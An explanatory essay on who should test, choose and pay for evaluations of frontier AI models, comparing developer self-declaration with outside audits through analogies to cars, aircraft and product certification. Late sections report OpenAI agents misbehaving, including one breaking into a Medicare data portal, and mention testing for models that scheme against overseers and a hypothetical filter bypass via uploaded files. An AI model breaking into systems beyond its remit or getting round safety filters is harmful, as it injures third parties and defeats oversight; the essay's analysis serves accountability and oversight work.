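# Self-Declared or Third-Party Evaluation of Frontier AI Models: Who Should Test, Choose and Pay

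## What is being compared: who tests, who chooses and who pays

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test those models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before and after release. The public has mostly had to take the developer's word for the results. In December 2026 six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed up to a voluntary accord with the White House under which each is to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company therefore chooses and pays its own auditor. The accord contains no rule on who is qualified to do the job or how to handle a conflict of interest, as Desai (2026) complained in *Schellman CEO*. The complaint is correct, although Desai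 runs a firm that sells such assessments and so has a commercial interest in making it. The accord also sets no date by which the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Can the public rely on a developer's own report about its model, and how much more can it rely on a report from an outsider whom the developer chose and paid?

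An evaluation of a frontier model tests what the model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. To test for a dangerous capability, evaluators might see whether the model can break into a mock company network unaided. To test a safeguard, they might spend a week trying to get instructions for a nerve agent from a model that is supposed to refuse, and count how often they succeed. The results would be reassuring if the model failed to break into the network, or if the evaluators failed to get the instructions.

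### The vocabulary of checking

Makers of boilers, toys and medical devices have had to show for decades that their products meet requirements, and a standard vocabulary exists for the ways of doing it. It is in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Conformity assessment means demonstrating that something meets stated requirements. The something can be a product, a process, a person, a company or a claim, and the demonstration can come out negative. ISO/IEC sort the people who do the assessing by their relation to the thing they assess:

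- A **first party** provides the thing, or is the thing. A developer that tests its own model is a first party.
- A **second party** has a user's interest in it, as a bank does when it tests a model before buying access.
- A **third party** is independent of the provider and has no user's interest either.

According to the notes under these definitions, an outside body's work still counts as first-party if the body acts on the provider's behalf and under the provider's control. The standard example is a consultant who carries out a company's internal audit. Some outside testing of AI models may well fall into this category. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, says outside assessors can be used to supplement a developer's staff when testing is heavy or the subject is specialised. Such assessors might be excellent testers, but if the developer directs their work, they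 are not a third party in ISO/IEC's sense, even if the developer publicly calls them one.

According to the other note, these "parties" should not be confused with the parties to a contract. Who pays is not part of the definition. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another's control or authority. They define impartiality separately, as objectivity about the outcome, which can mean freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest. A firm that takes no orders from a developer but depends on that developer's fees could be independent and still have a conflict of interest. Most of the argument about client-paid evaluators is about this difference between independence and impartiality.

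(Government testers fit the scheme awkwardly. ISO/IEC give regulators that enforce consumer-protection law as an example of a second party, because they stand in for users. Writers on AI usually call a government tester a third party. "Government tester" avoids the quarrel.)

After an assessment, someone may issue a statement that the thing assessed meets the requirements. This statement is called a declaration (informally, a self-declaration) if the provider issues it, and a certification if a third party does. Accreditation is a third party's statement that a certifier or laboratory is itself competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. According to its *conformity assessment* page, anyone who wants a certificate must go to an outside certification body.

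By this logic, "self-certification" is a contradiction in terms. ISO/IEC's *General criteria for supplier's declaration of conformity* (1996), since superseded, told people to stop using the term. It allowed a supplier to base its declaration on tests by a first, second or third party, and held the supplier fully responsible in every case. The AI equivalent of this declaration is the system card, in which a developer reports a model's evaluations, usually at release. A system card that quotes an outside laboratory's findings is still the developer's declaration, because the developer decided what to quote.

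### Evaluating a model and auditing a company

The promise to hire an "auditor" to monitor "model safety" conflates two jobs. The accord's original September text did the same. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that, under that text, an outside "auditor or evaluator" would assess whether a company's controls are working.

An evaluation typically measures a property of a model and needs no pass mark. A laboratory can report how far a model got through a hacking exercise and leave others to judge whether that is too far. An audit starts from a claim or a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic examination, by someone qualified, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation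 meets the standard. The auditor may use evaluations as evidence, along with logs, minutes and interviews with staff.

Testing only the model can miss risks that come from how the company uses and protects it. A model might refuse every request for help with a weapon during a week of expert attacks, and the evaluator might report this truthfully. Meanwhile, the developer's own researchers might be using a version with the safeguards switched off, and the model might be stored on a poorly guarded server. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to treat a finding about one component as a finding about the whole organisation, and they point out that a model can cause harm without ever reaching the public.

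An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party every year for an "independent audit of compliance" with the statute, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). The audit examines the company's conduct, and an auditor could presumably complete much of it without running a new test on any model. Outside evaluators have mostly tested models instead. They have generally had no access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard for them to judge a company's internal safeguards.

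Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, makes a slightly different distinction in notes on the forum LessWrong. He separates assessors who generate facts, by attacking the filter and recording what happens, from those who analyse evidence that mostly comes from the developer. METR, a non-profit evaluator, does the first when it runs a dangerous-capability test, and did the second when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Shlegeris doubts that one organisation should do both, since the skills differ so much, and finds it odd that papers on AI auditing, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, so often lump them together. The distinction matters for who should choose and pay because a reviewer of evidence depends on what the developer hands over, even if somebody else pays the reviewer.

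### Six choices inside one question

"Self-declared or third-party?" sounds like a question with two possible answers. At least six separate choices are hiding in it.

1. **Who sets the standard?** This includes the scope, meaning which risks the testers look at and what counts as a pass. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, tests within it and issues a favourable report, which customers then take for an endorsement of the whole system. Under the accord, the companies' deadline for having their own minimum internal standards in place is 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor. For ISO/IEC an audit works the other way round, with the requirements fixed before it begins.
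2. **Who runs the test?** This is the only one of the six that the phrase "third-party testing" clearly answers.
3. **Who chooses the tester?**
4. **Who pays?** Paying and choosing usually go together, but they can come apart. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, distinguish evaluators whom a developer lets in from evaluators whom a developer commissions and pays. An evaluator who takes no fee avoids the most obvious conflict of interest and still needs the invitation.
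5. **Who sees the full result?** Brundage and colleagues would give the complete audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version.
6. **Who can act on it?** Someone may have the power to delay a release, order a repair or withdraw a certificate. Or nobody outside the company does, and the report is advice.

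Kalkar and colleagues write that frontier developers now largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. This is also true of much outside evaluation, because outside evaluators get access on terms the developer sets.

### One release under four arrangements

An imaginary developer, Larkfield, is about to release a model with a filter meant to block requests for help with biological weapons. Larkfield's policy is to release the model only if the filter holds against "determined" attackers, but the policy doesn't specify how many hours of attack the filter must withstand. No one outside Larkfield knows that an attacker can get past the filter in about six hours by hiding the request in uploaded files.

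In the *self-declared* case, Larkfield makes all six choices. Its own testers find the hole. Managers discuss whether six hours of effort counts as determined or ordinary, conclude that few real attackers would persist that long, and write in the system card that the filter met the company's standard. They may be right, but neither the six hours nor the discussion appears in the system card.

*Larkfield hires an outside evaluator.* The contract covers attacks typed into the chat window, because that is how most customers will use the model. The firm works hard for two weeks, finds no way through, and reports that. Someone outside Larkfield has now run the test and seen the full results, but Larkfield set the scope, chose and paid the firm, and still decides whether to release the model. A firm that did find the hole would give Larkfield a chance to close it. A better contract would also help,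 for example by covering all kinds of input and letting the firm publish without Larkfield's approval, but Larkfield decides whether to grant those terms.

*A regulator assigns the evaluator and a pooled fund pays it.* All frontier developers pay into a fund that none of them controls. The regulator picks a firm from a list of accredited evaluators and prescribes forty hours of attacks through any kind of input. The firm finds the hole, and its full report goes to the regulator and to Larkfield on the same day. The firm could be the same one as before, with the same staff. Larkfield still helps to fund the work but no longer controls where its money goes. Many of the details could go wrong, and Kalkar and colleagues treat collecting the money, selecting the evaluators and paying them as separate design problems.

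*A government tester.* Civil servants attack the filter, and taxpayers pay for it. If the law requires Larkfield to submit the model, the agency can set its own standard and doesn't need to please Larkfield. If testing is voluntary, Larkfield decides whether and when to hand the model over, and the agency can do little more than tell Larkfield what it found. Those findings can still be useful. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government institutes found safety problems before release and that developers then fixed them, although the decision to fix them was up to the developers.

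| | Self-declared | Hired by the developer | Assigned, with a pooled fund | Government tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the standard | Developer | Developer, by contract | Regulator | Agency, if testing is compulsory |
| Runs the test | Developer's staff | Outside firm | Outside firm | Agency's staff |
| Chooses the tester | Developer | Developer | Regulator | Government, though a developer can decline voluntary tests |
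| Pays | Developer | Developer | All developers, through the fund | Taxpayers |
| Sees the full result | Developer | Developer and firm | Developer, firm and regulator | Developer and agency |
| Can act on it | Developer | Developer | Regulator, if the law gives it the power | Government, if the law gives it the power |

Hiring an outside firm changes little in this table. Moving from a hired firm to an assigned one changes more, although both arrangements are called third-party evaluation.

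Real arrangements also combine features from different columns. A developer could declare that it conforms to a standard that a public body wrote, while a regulator could pull the product from the market if the declaration were false. This is formally self-declaration, but the developer doesn't control the standard and has only part of the power to act.

### Accuracy, and how an outsider could know

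Two tests apply to every one of these arrangements. Is the report accurate? And can an outsider tell that it is?

A report can be inaccurate because someone slanted it, or because an honest evaluator had too little access or ran a poor test. Changing who pays does not fix a poor test. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, says outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but warns that it remains notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what their designers intend.

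Even if every line of Larkfield's system card is accurate, a reader can't distinguish it from a card that leaves out the awkward parts. Brundage and colleagues note that a company knows its systems from the inside but has a conflict of interest, while outsiders may have no such conflict but often lack the access they need to judge the risk. An in-house report can therefore be harder to believe than an outside one, even when it is better informed.

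Publishing everything would help, but it is sometimes too risky. A full account of the hole in Larkfield's filter, for example, would also show people how to exploit it. So an assessor often has to see private evidence and give the public only a conclusion. Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult and with some regret about the name. In the extreme case, the report amounts to "based on private facts, things look ok". Readers of such a report cannot check the reasoning, but they can look at who chose the assessor, who paid, whether anyone accredited the assessor, and whether someone else ever repeats part of the work to see if the first report was right (a "backcheck").

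Even then, a reader can trust a report and misunderstand what it covers. Financial auditors use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and what the auditor agreed to examine. The firm that Larkfield hired reported truthfully on attacks through the chat window, but nobody tested the filter. A hospital that bought the model because of that report, believing the filter had been checked, would be mistaken.

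## Self-declaration in other industries

In the European Union, a manufacturer can sell a toaster without outside approval. It tests the toaster (or pays someone else to), keeps a file of the results, signs a declaration that the toaster meets EU requirements, and puts on the CE mark. In 2008 the European Commission formally asked the United States to accept the same procedure for electrical equipment in workplaces, which American rules require an independent laboratory to approve. The American workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), refused. OSHA's *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010) gives its reasons and the Commission's.

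Taking the Commission's side of that argument together with the practice of other regulators, the case for self-declaration runs roughly like this:

1. The maker knows the product better than any outsider does.
2. If the product has a defect, the defect will show up after sale, in time for someone to put it right.
3. A public authority can buy the product and test it.
4. Penalties and lawsuits make a false declaration cost more than an honest one.
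5. So a compulsory outside check before sale would add expense and delay, and not much safety.

The argument for self-declaration assumes that if a manufacturer keeps quiet about a known fault, customers or officials will find it, and the manufacturer will be worse off for having done so. The argument therefore doesn't depend on manufacturers being especially honest. Both assumptions hold only in some industries.

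### The maker knows the product best

The record of American carmakers supports this premise. US law makes manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve vehicles beforehand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety*, though European authorities do. There were 891 vehicle recalls in 2025, covering 29.3 million vehicles, and manufacturers acted without the agency's influence in 789 of them (NHTSA, 2026). 649 of the recalls concerned safety defects rather than breaches of a standard, so an outside laboratory testing against the federal standards might well have passed those vehicles.

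In the same tables, however, the 102 recalls that NHTSA influenced covered 14.8 million vehicles, slightly more than all the other recalls combined. The totals don't show whether makers volunteer small recalls but resist large ones, or whether NHTSA sensibly spends its time on the large ones.

In 2006, authorities from 15 EU countries began testing portable lamps, which makers and importers may sell on their own declaration. Of 226 lamps, 162 failed at least one technical requirement, and 74 had serious hazards. The sellers often had no technical file, or had one that didn't match the lamp. An importer who signs a declaration without testing the lamp has no special knowledge of it. The European Commission fairly objected that the authorities had chosen lamps because of their bad record, and the authorities themselves said their results gave no dependable estimate for the whole market. OSHA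 replied that the lamps were nevertheless on sale.

Underwriters Laboratories, whose business is certifying products, gave OSHA broader figures, reporting that between 14% and 45% of products, depending on the industry, failed when it first tested them. The Commission reasonably replied that manufacturers send prototypes to a laboratory to find faults, and that a manufacturer declaring for itself would run the same tests and fix the same faults, but it had no data showing that manufacturers do so.

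Boeing is a harder case because it knew about a hazard in its aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify every new airliner, but it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. In its final report of September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that several of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about this, and found no evidence that they had told the FAA. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

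The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the FAA representatives who replied perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Even if the maker knows its product best, the public may not benefit when the people with that knowledge answer to managers who have a delivery date to meet. The arrangement also looked like government certification to passengers.

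### Defects show up in time

Energy Star is the American government's label for efficient appliances, and in 2010 most manufacturers got it by reporting their own figures. The label helps to sell appliances, so some companies test their competitors' products. *Energy Star Program* (2010), from Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office, describes two cases. After competitors complained about LG's refrigerators, the Department of Energy agreed with LG on how to test them, and later ordered LG to take the label off some models. Haier agreed to repair four freezer models free of charge because a faulty part might have made them use more electricity than Haier had reported. Customers had slightly higher electricity bills in the meantime.

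General Motors fitted millions of cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. The resulting crashes looked much like any others. GM engineers had known about the switch for roughly a decade before the company recalled the cars in 2014. James (2026), in *NHTSA criticised over GM ignition switch*, links at least 100 deaths to the switch and describes a federal investigation that blamed ineffective management and insufficiently trained staff at NHTSA for the agency's failure to spot the defect. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reported on a federal audit that found similar problems. NHTSA had turned down 32 of 56 proposals to investigate possible defects in 2013, and had no documented reason for 18 of those refusals. The agency also wasn't checking whether manufacturers' crash data were complete, so part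 of the after-sale check was itself a kind of self-declaration.

Even after a defect is found, some owners presumably keep driving with it, because recalls don't reach every affected vehicle. According to NHTSA, the average recall reached 61.5% of affected vehicles for recalls from 2021 and 73.4% for those from 2024.

The defect in the 737 MAX had shown up by the end of 2018. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second one crashed less than five months after the first.

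### A public authority can buy the product and test it

NHTSA has done this since 1968, and its *OVSC Mission* explains how. The agency buys new cars from ordinary dealers, so the maker can't send a specially prepared one. It hires independent laboratories to run its step-by-step tests. If a car seems to fail, the maker may examine the car, check the instruments' calibration and question the laboratory's staff. If the failure is confirmed and the maker still won't recall the model, the case can go to a public hearing and a formal decision by the agency's head. As in many certification schemes, an outside laboratory does the testing, but NHTSA chooses and pays it.

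Self-declaration needs a standard that fits the product. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, into commercial service in Austin, Texas, having certified that they met every applicable standard. On the same day NHTSA opened an audit of the process and data behind that certification, including how far it relied on Tesla's view that some standards didn't apply (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). NHTSA could not find that out by buying a Cybercab and crash-testing it.

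Checking self-declared products also takes money. Most EU countries had fewer than ten inspectors for the directive that covers electrical goods, according to comments OSHA received. OSHA, whose whole budget was $558 million, estimated that policing self-declared equipment would cost it about $360 million a year, against about $1 million for overseeing the independent laboratories. OSHA plainly didn't want the job and may have guessed high (although one commenter's figures implied $600 million), and the comparison leaves out the fees that manufacturers pay the laboratories. Still, self-declaration is cheap for the maker partly because it moves the cost of checking to the taxpayer, and legislatures don't reliably fund it. NHTSA shrank from a peak of 790 employees in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). Even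 before that, the agency missed its own deadlines or didn't follow its own procedures more than 90% of the time, according to an audit described in Webb's *Feds Fault NHTSA On Failure To Meet Deadlines For Safety Investigations* (2023).

### A false declaration costs more than an honest one

When commenters pointed out that America already trusts carmakers to certify their own cars, OSHA answered partly that a few large, well-known companies dominate the car industry. Those companies will still be there next year, and a recall costs them a great deal, whereas a small foreign maker of extension cords may be impossible to find. Toy Industries of Europe, which represents the established brands, similarly says that 98.6% of the EU's safety alerts about toys in 2022 concerned traders with no connection to reputable brands or retailers. The group has an interest in promoting that figure, but it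 is what we would expect if concern for their reputation leads known brands to follow the rules.

The threat of a serious penalty does not always stop companies, even large ones, from hiding defects. Toyota forfeited $1.2 billion for intentionally concealing information about defects from NHTSA, according to the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General.

Self-declaration is also open to companies with nothing to lose. In an investigation from June 2009 to March 2010, GAO invented four manufacturers, with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and applied for the Energy Star label for 20 products that did not exist. The programme approved 15, rejected 2 and never answered about the other 3. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It also approved a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, because the energy figures passed an automated plausibility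 check and probably nobody read the description. Another approved product was a room air cleaner, pictured on the company's website as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Real companies then wrote to two of the fake firms asking to buy products.

Officials told GAO that the threat of prosecution for false statements had some deterrent value. The warning on the forms cited the wrong title of the US Code, and some forms had no warning.

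GAO tested whether false applications could win approval. It didn't measure how many manufacturers lie, or test the programme's checks on goods already in the shops. Only 4 of the 20 products needed any third-party verification, and that requirement stopped a fake only when officials checked with the outside body. The programme turned down a fan and a light bulb because officials followed up with outside bodies that the programme had designated. For the air cleaner, GAO left the laboratory's file number blank, assured officials by email that the product met the standard, and got its approval. The fourth product, a string of lights, was one of the products that never got an answer.

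The Environmental Protection Agency, which ran the programme with the Department of Energy, was already planning to introduce independent testing for most products. Since 2011, a manufacturer has needed a certificate from an outside body that the agency recognises, based on tests in a recognised laboratory, before it can use the label. The manufacturer still chooses and pays that body.

### Do certified products do better?

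Neither these failures nor a survey that certifiers often quote proves that certified products are safer. In 2022 the TIC Council, the trade association of testing and certification companies, bought 120 electrical products in seven EU countries, including irons, hair dryers and battery chargers. An independent laboratory found that 85 of them failed European safety standards and that 28 of those 85 were dangerous. Nemko's *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023) and Intertek's *15% increase in unsafe CE-marked products on the EU market since 2017* (2023) explain that every product in the sample carried a CE mark on the seller's own declaration and no sign of a third-party assessment. Neither describes a comparison group of certified products, and without one the survey can't show whether certification would have helped.

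The Council's members sell certification, and they also bought the products for the survey. Intertek's chief certification officer bought 20 of them in four shops in Stockholm. Intertek emphasizes that the share of dangerous products rose from 17% in the previous survey to 23% in 2022. With only 120 products, the margin of error on the 23% is about seven or eight points either way, so the rise could easily be chance.

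The high failure rate itself is harder to dismiss, because public authorities with no commercial interest have found similar results. The British product safety regulator, OPSS, tested 700 consumer products in 2021 and 2022 and found 360 fully compliant, according to its *Product safety baseline compliance research*, although some of the failures were only in the labelling. In CASP, a programme in which EU authorities test products together, 58 of 73 travel adaptors failed at least one requirement of the testing plan, though all 73 resisted abnormal heat and fire. A headline percentage for non-compliance usually combines minor faults, such as a missing label, with dangerous ones, such as an electrically live casing.

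According to OSHA, commenters agreed that no data in America or Europe could separate the safety of certified electrical equipment from that of uncertified equipment. OSHA made its own rough comparison of injury rates for 2005. American workers suffered 0.46 injuries per 100,000 from contact with electrical tools, appliances and similar equipment, while European workers suffered 0.87 from electrical faults in equipment. OSHA listed several reasons to be careful with these figures. Another reason is that the gap was proportionally almost as wide, 1.76 against 3.01, for contact with electricity in general, which includes contact with many live wires that appliance laboratories don't test.

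American children's products offer a better comparison, though an imperfect one. After a wave of recalls of toys with lead paint in 2007, Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. The maker of an ordinary product that falls under a safety rule, such as a mattress, still issues its own certificate based on its own testing programme. The maker of a children's product has to send samples to a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission has accepted. The maker may own the laboratory if the Commission is satisfied that managers can't influence its results. By the Commission's count, toy recalls fell from 172 in fiscal year 2008 to 31 in fiscal year 2013. But the same law also cut the permitted amount of lead, made a voluntary toy standard compulsory and raised the maximum fines, and the number of recalls depends on how hard inspectors look. It is therefore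 unclear how much of the fall, if any, was due to outside testing.

### Which premises hold for a frontier model

The European Commission asked OSHA to accept self-declaration only for what it called low-risk products. It agreed that electrical equipment used in radiology or explosive atmospheres needs third-party approval. A developer that wants to self-declare the safety of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon is asking for more than the Commission did.

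A frontier developer knows its model better than outsiders do, at least in the sense that it holds the model's weights, training records and usage logs. But it may still not know enough. A carmaker's engineers designed the brakes part by part and know how brakes fail, whereas AI developers train their models and then have to find out by experiment what the models can do. Boeing's problem applies too, since a worrying result can be widely known among staff but left out of the system card.

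Some defects show up in time, but the most harmful ones may not. If a model invents legal citations or gives in to a simple trick, users will find out within days and complain in public. The developer of a hosted model can then fix it for every customer at once, which is far better than a car recall, though it can't fix copies people have already downloaded. But suppose a model has a one-in-five chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe, which nearly anyone would call intolerable. It would still have a four-in-five chance of finishing its first year with a spotless record. If a catastrophe did happen, investigators might struggle to connect it to a model, as they struggled to connect scattered car crashes to a switch, and nobody can recall a pathogen once it is released. The premise that defects show up in time is false for harms of this kind. The rest of the argument depends on that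 premise more than any other, because fines and lawsuits usually come only after somebody notices the damage.

A public authority can buy access to a released model as easily as NHTSA buys a car, but not to a version that only the developer's staff use. The developer may also change the released model a week after the test. There are also few standards to test a model against. NHTSA's laboratories follow a written procedure for each standard, but an AI agency would spend much of its time asking whether the developer had interpreted the requirements in its own favour, as NHTSA is doing with the Cybercab.

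When it comes to penalties, frontier developers are more like carmakers than lamp importers, because they are few, rich and easy to find, and they care what customers think. Liability for harm is still limited, because a company can't pay out more than it owns, and a catastrophe could cost far more than that. A penalty for a false declaration avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone being harmed. It does require an authority with the power to demand the records behind a system card and the staff to read them.

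## How frontier models are evaluated now, and who pays

Developers still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and the evaluator's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, and outside evaluators ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per system card. The same few outside evaluators appear on the cards of several developers, and some take money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

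### What the count leaves out

The paper counts all evaluations equally. A multiple-choice quiz about viruses that a script finishes in about an hour would add one to the total, and so would a month-long study of whether novices with a chatbot can do real laboratory work. The 68% is therefore the developers' share of the number of evaluations, not their share of the total work or of the work that mattered.

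Developers also decide what goes into a system card. If a developer left out an outside firm's embarrassing finding, the count would miss both the finding and the firm. A model that a company uses only internally may have no public card at all. Many outsiders also test models after release without asking anyone, and developers have little reason to cite them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh, Chim and colleagues, 2025) found 248 third-party sources on social effects such as bias and privacy alone. So outside testing as a whole is probably less scarce than system cards make it look, though it may well be that scarce before release, when the developer could still change its mind.

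The funding half of the map depends on what evaluators and funders choose to disclose, and some have reasons to be discreet. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its policy covers funding and relationships with developers as well as technical secrets. For an unreleased model, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use codenames. Developers would not hand over unreleased models without such precautions, but the secrecy means that the map shows only the minimum number of ties.

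The ties it does show lead back to a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders. They are more concentrated than chance would produce, but that comparison reveals little because funders don't award grants at random. Individual cases are more informative. Epoch AI, for example, is a non-profit that builds benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI models. Its *Funders* lists about $50 million in donations with stated amounts, of which about $47.8 million came from a single foundation, Coefficient Giving. Epoch also lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI among its 2025 engagements. A map of grants and fees would not show that Epoch invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, as part of a diversified portfolio.

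A foundation has no model to sell, so its money creates a different problem from a developer's. An evaluator with one big donor can't easily afford to lose it, and several evaluators with the same donors may come to share an outlook. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have come under attack for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded much of the research on AI risk. If the critics are right, these evaluators would tend to exaggerate the danger, while a developer's fee would presumably lead an evaluator to understate it. These biases wouldn't cancel out, because they would affect different evaluators examining different things.

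### What developers report about their own models

Reuel and colleagues compared their 248 outside sources with 186 reports that developers had released with their own models, and also interviewed developers. The developers' reporting on social effects was sparse and often superficial, and it was getting worse on bias and environmental impact. The outside sources covered bias, harmful content and performance differences between groups more broadly and rigorously.

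However, outsiders couldn't fill every gap. Only the developer knows where the training data came from, what the computing cost, or who did the content moderation and under what conditions. According to the interviews, developers give these disclosures low priority unless they help to sell the product or satisfy a rule. Hiring more evaluators wouldn't change that, but a law requiring the disclosures might.

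That study is about social effects, and developers arguably test more carefully for biological weapons and hacking risks, which their own safety policies commit them to test for. But even for these risks, their commitments to outside testing are weak. In its framework, OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible" if it decides a release warrants deeper testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the framework 25% for its provisions on having outsiders replicate evaluations. The grade covers only written commitments, which a company can exceed, and in 2026 OpenAI was one of four developers that let METR test internal models.

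Anthropic publishes the most detailed self-assessments, in periodic Risk Reports. An outsider read both the public and private versions of the August 2026 report, which gives some evidence of how they differ. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Anthropic as less sure in the private version. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

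The public sentence was defensible, so a penalty for false declarations would not apply to it. But a reader would have concluded that Anthropic was comfortably below a threshold it may have reached. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

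### Do developers admit it when things go wrong?

A developer's account of its tests is easier to believe if the developer also reports its failures. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported serious failures in 2026.

Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In its August Risk Report, it disclosed that for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters had not been running on many of its conversations with contractors. The number was 133 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the risk report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developer didn't intend) from "very low" to "low", and revealed an internal model that it has no plans to release.

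This is quite good evidence of candour, because an outsider would have struggled to discover the gap in the filters and Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says he had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing alarming things that it didn't have to, provided that it wasn't silently omitting the worst of it. No number of admissions can establish that, because a company that admits to five failures may have had many more.

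Anyone who relied on Anthropic's safeguards would have assumed that its filters were on. For those eleven months, even an honest description of the safeguards would have been wrong about those conversations, whether or not anyone at Anthropic knew. A company can't disclose a fault it hasn't noticed, and an outside evaluator who attacked the public version of the model wouldn't have noticed this one either.

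AI agents are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In June one of OpenAI's agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

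OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing 19 embarrassing cases, but a break-in leaves traces on the victim's computers, so a developer that admits to one may only be disclosing it before someone else does. OpenAI's delay counts against it. A hospital choosing a model in July could not take the Medicare breach into account, and neither could the Australian officials responsible for the portal. Developers might reply that it takes time to find out what an agent did, and that a half-understood report can mislead people or help attackers. That would justify withholding technical details from the public for a while, but it is a much weaker reason for not telling the victim.

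So neither company hides everything, and their reports revealed some of the most important facts of the year. But both companies chose the timing and wording of their disclosures, and in the cases above those choices affected what other people could do.

### What outside evaluators take from developers

There are few outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues name four specialised private ones (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular) and a small number of government agencies. Each private evaluator tends to focus on particular risks. METR is known for measuring what AI agents can do unaided, and Apollo for testing whether a model schemes against the people in charge of it.

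METR relies on donations from foundations and individuals, with some money from the British government's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no funding from AI companies. It also can't accept donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction, which is sensible because those employees often own shares in their employer. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which it calls "significant free tokens", for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes the auditing of AI companies, similarly accepts API credits (prepaid use of a model) from them but no cash.

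The free tokens that developers give METR could create a conflict of interest, because testing an agent on long tasks uses enough of them to be worth real money. If a developer stopped providing them, METR could buy its own, provided its donors were willing to pay for them. But it can't buy access to an unreleased model, so it would worry more about losing access than about losing the tokens.

In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded" evaluator. Accenture's staff will work inside Anthropic, with access comparable to an employee's, to attack the models, test the safeguards and assess whether the models are aligned. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such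 work. That figure is a forecast of each company's spending, not Accenture's fee.

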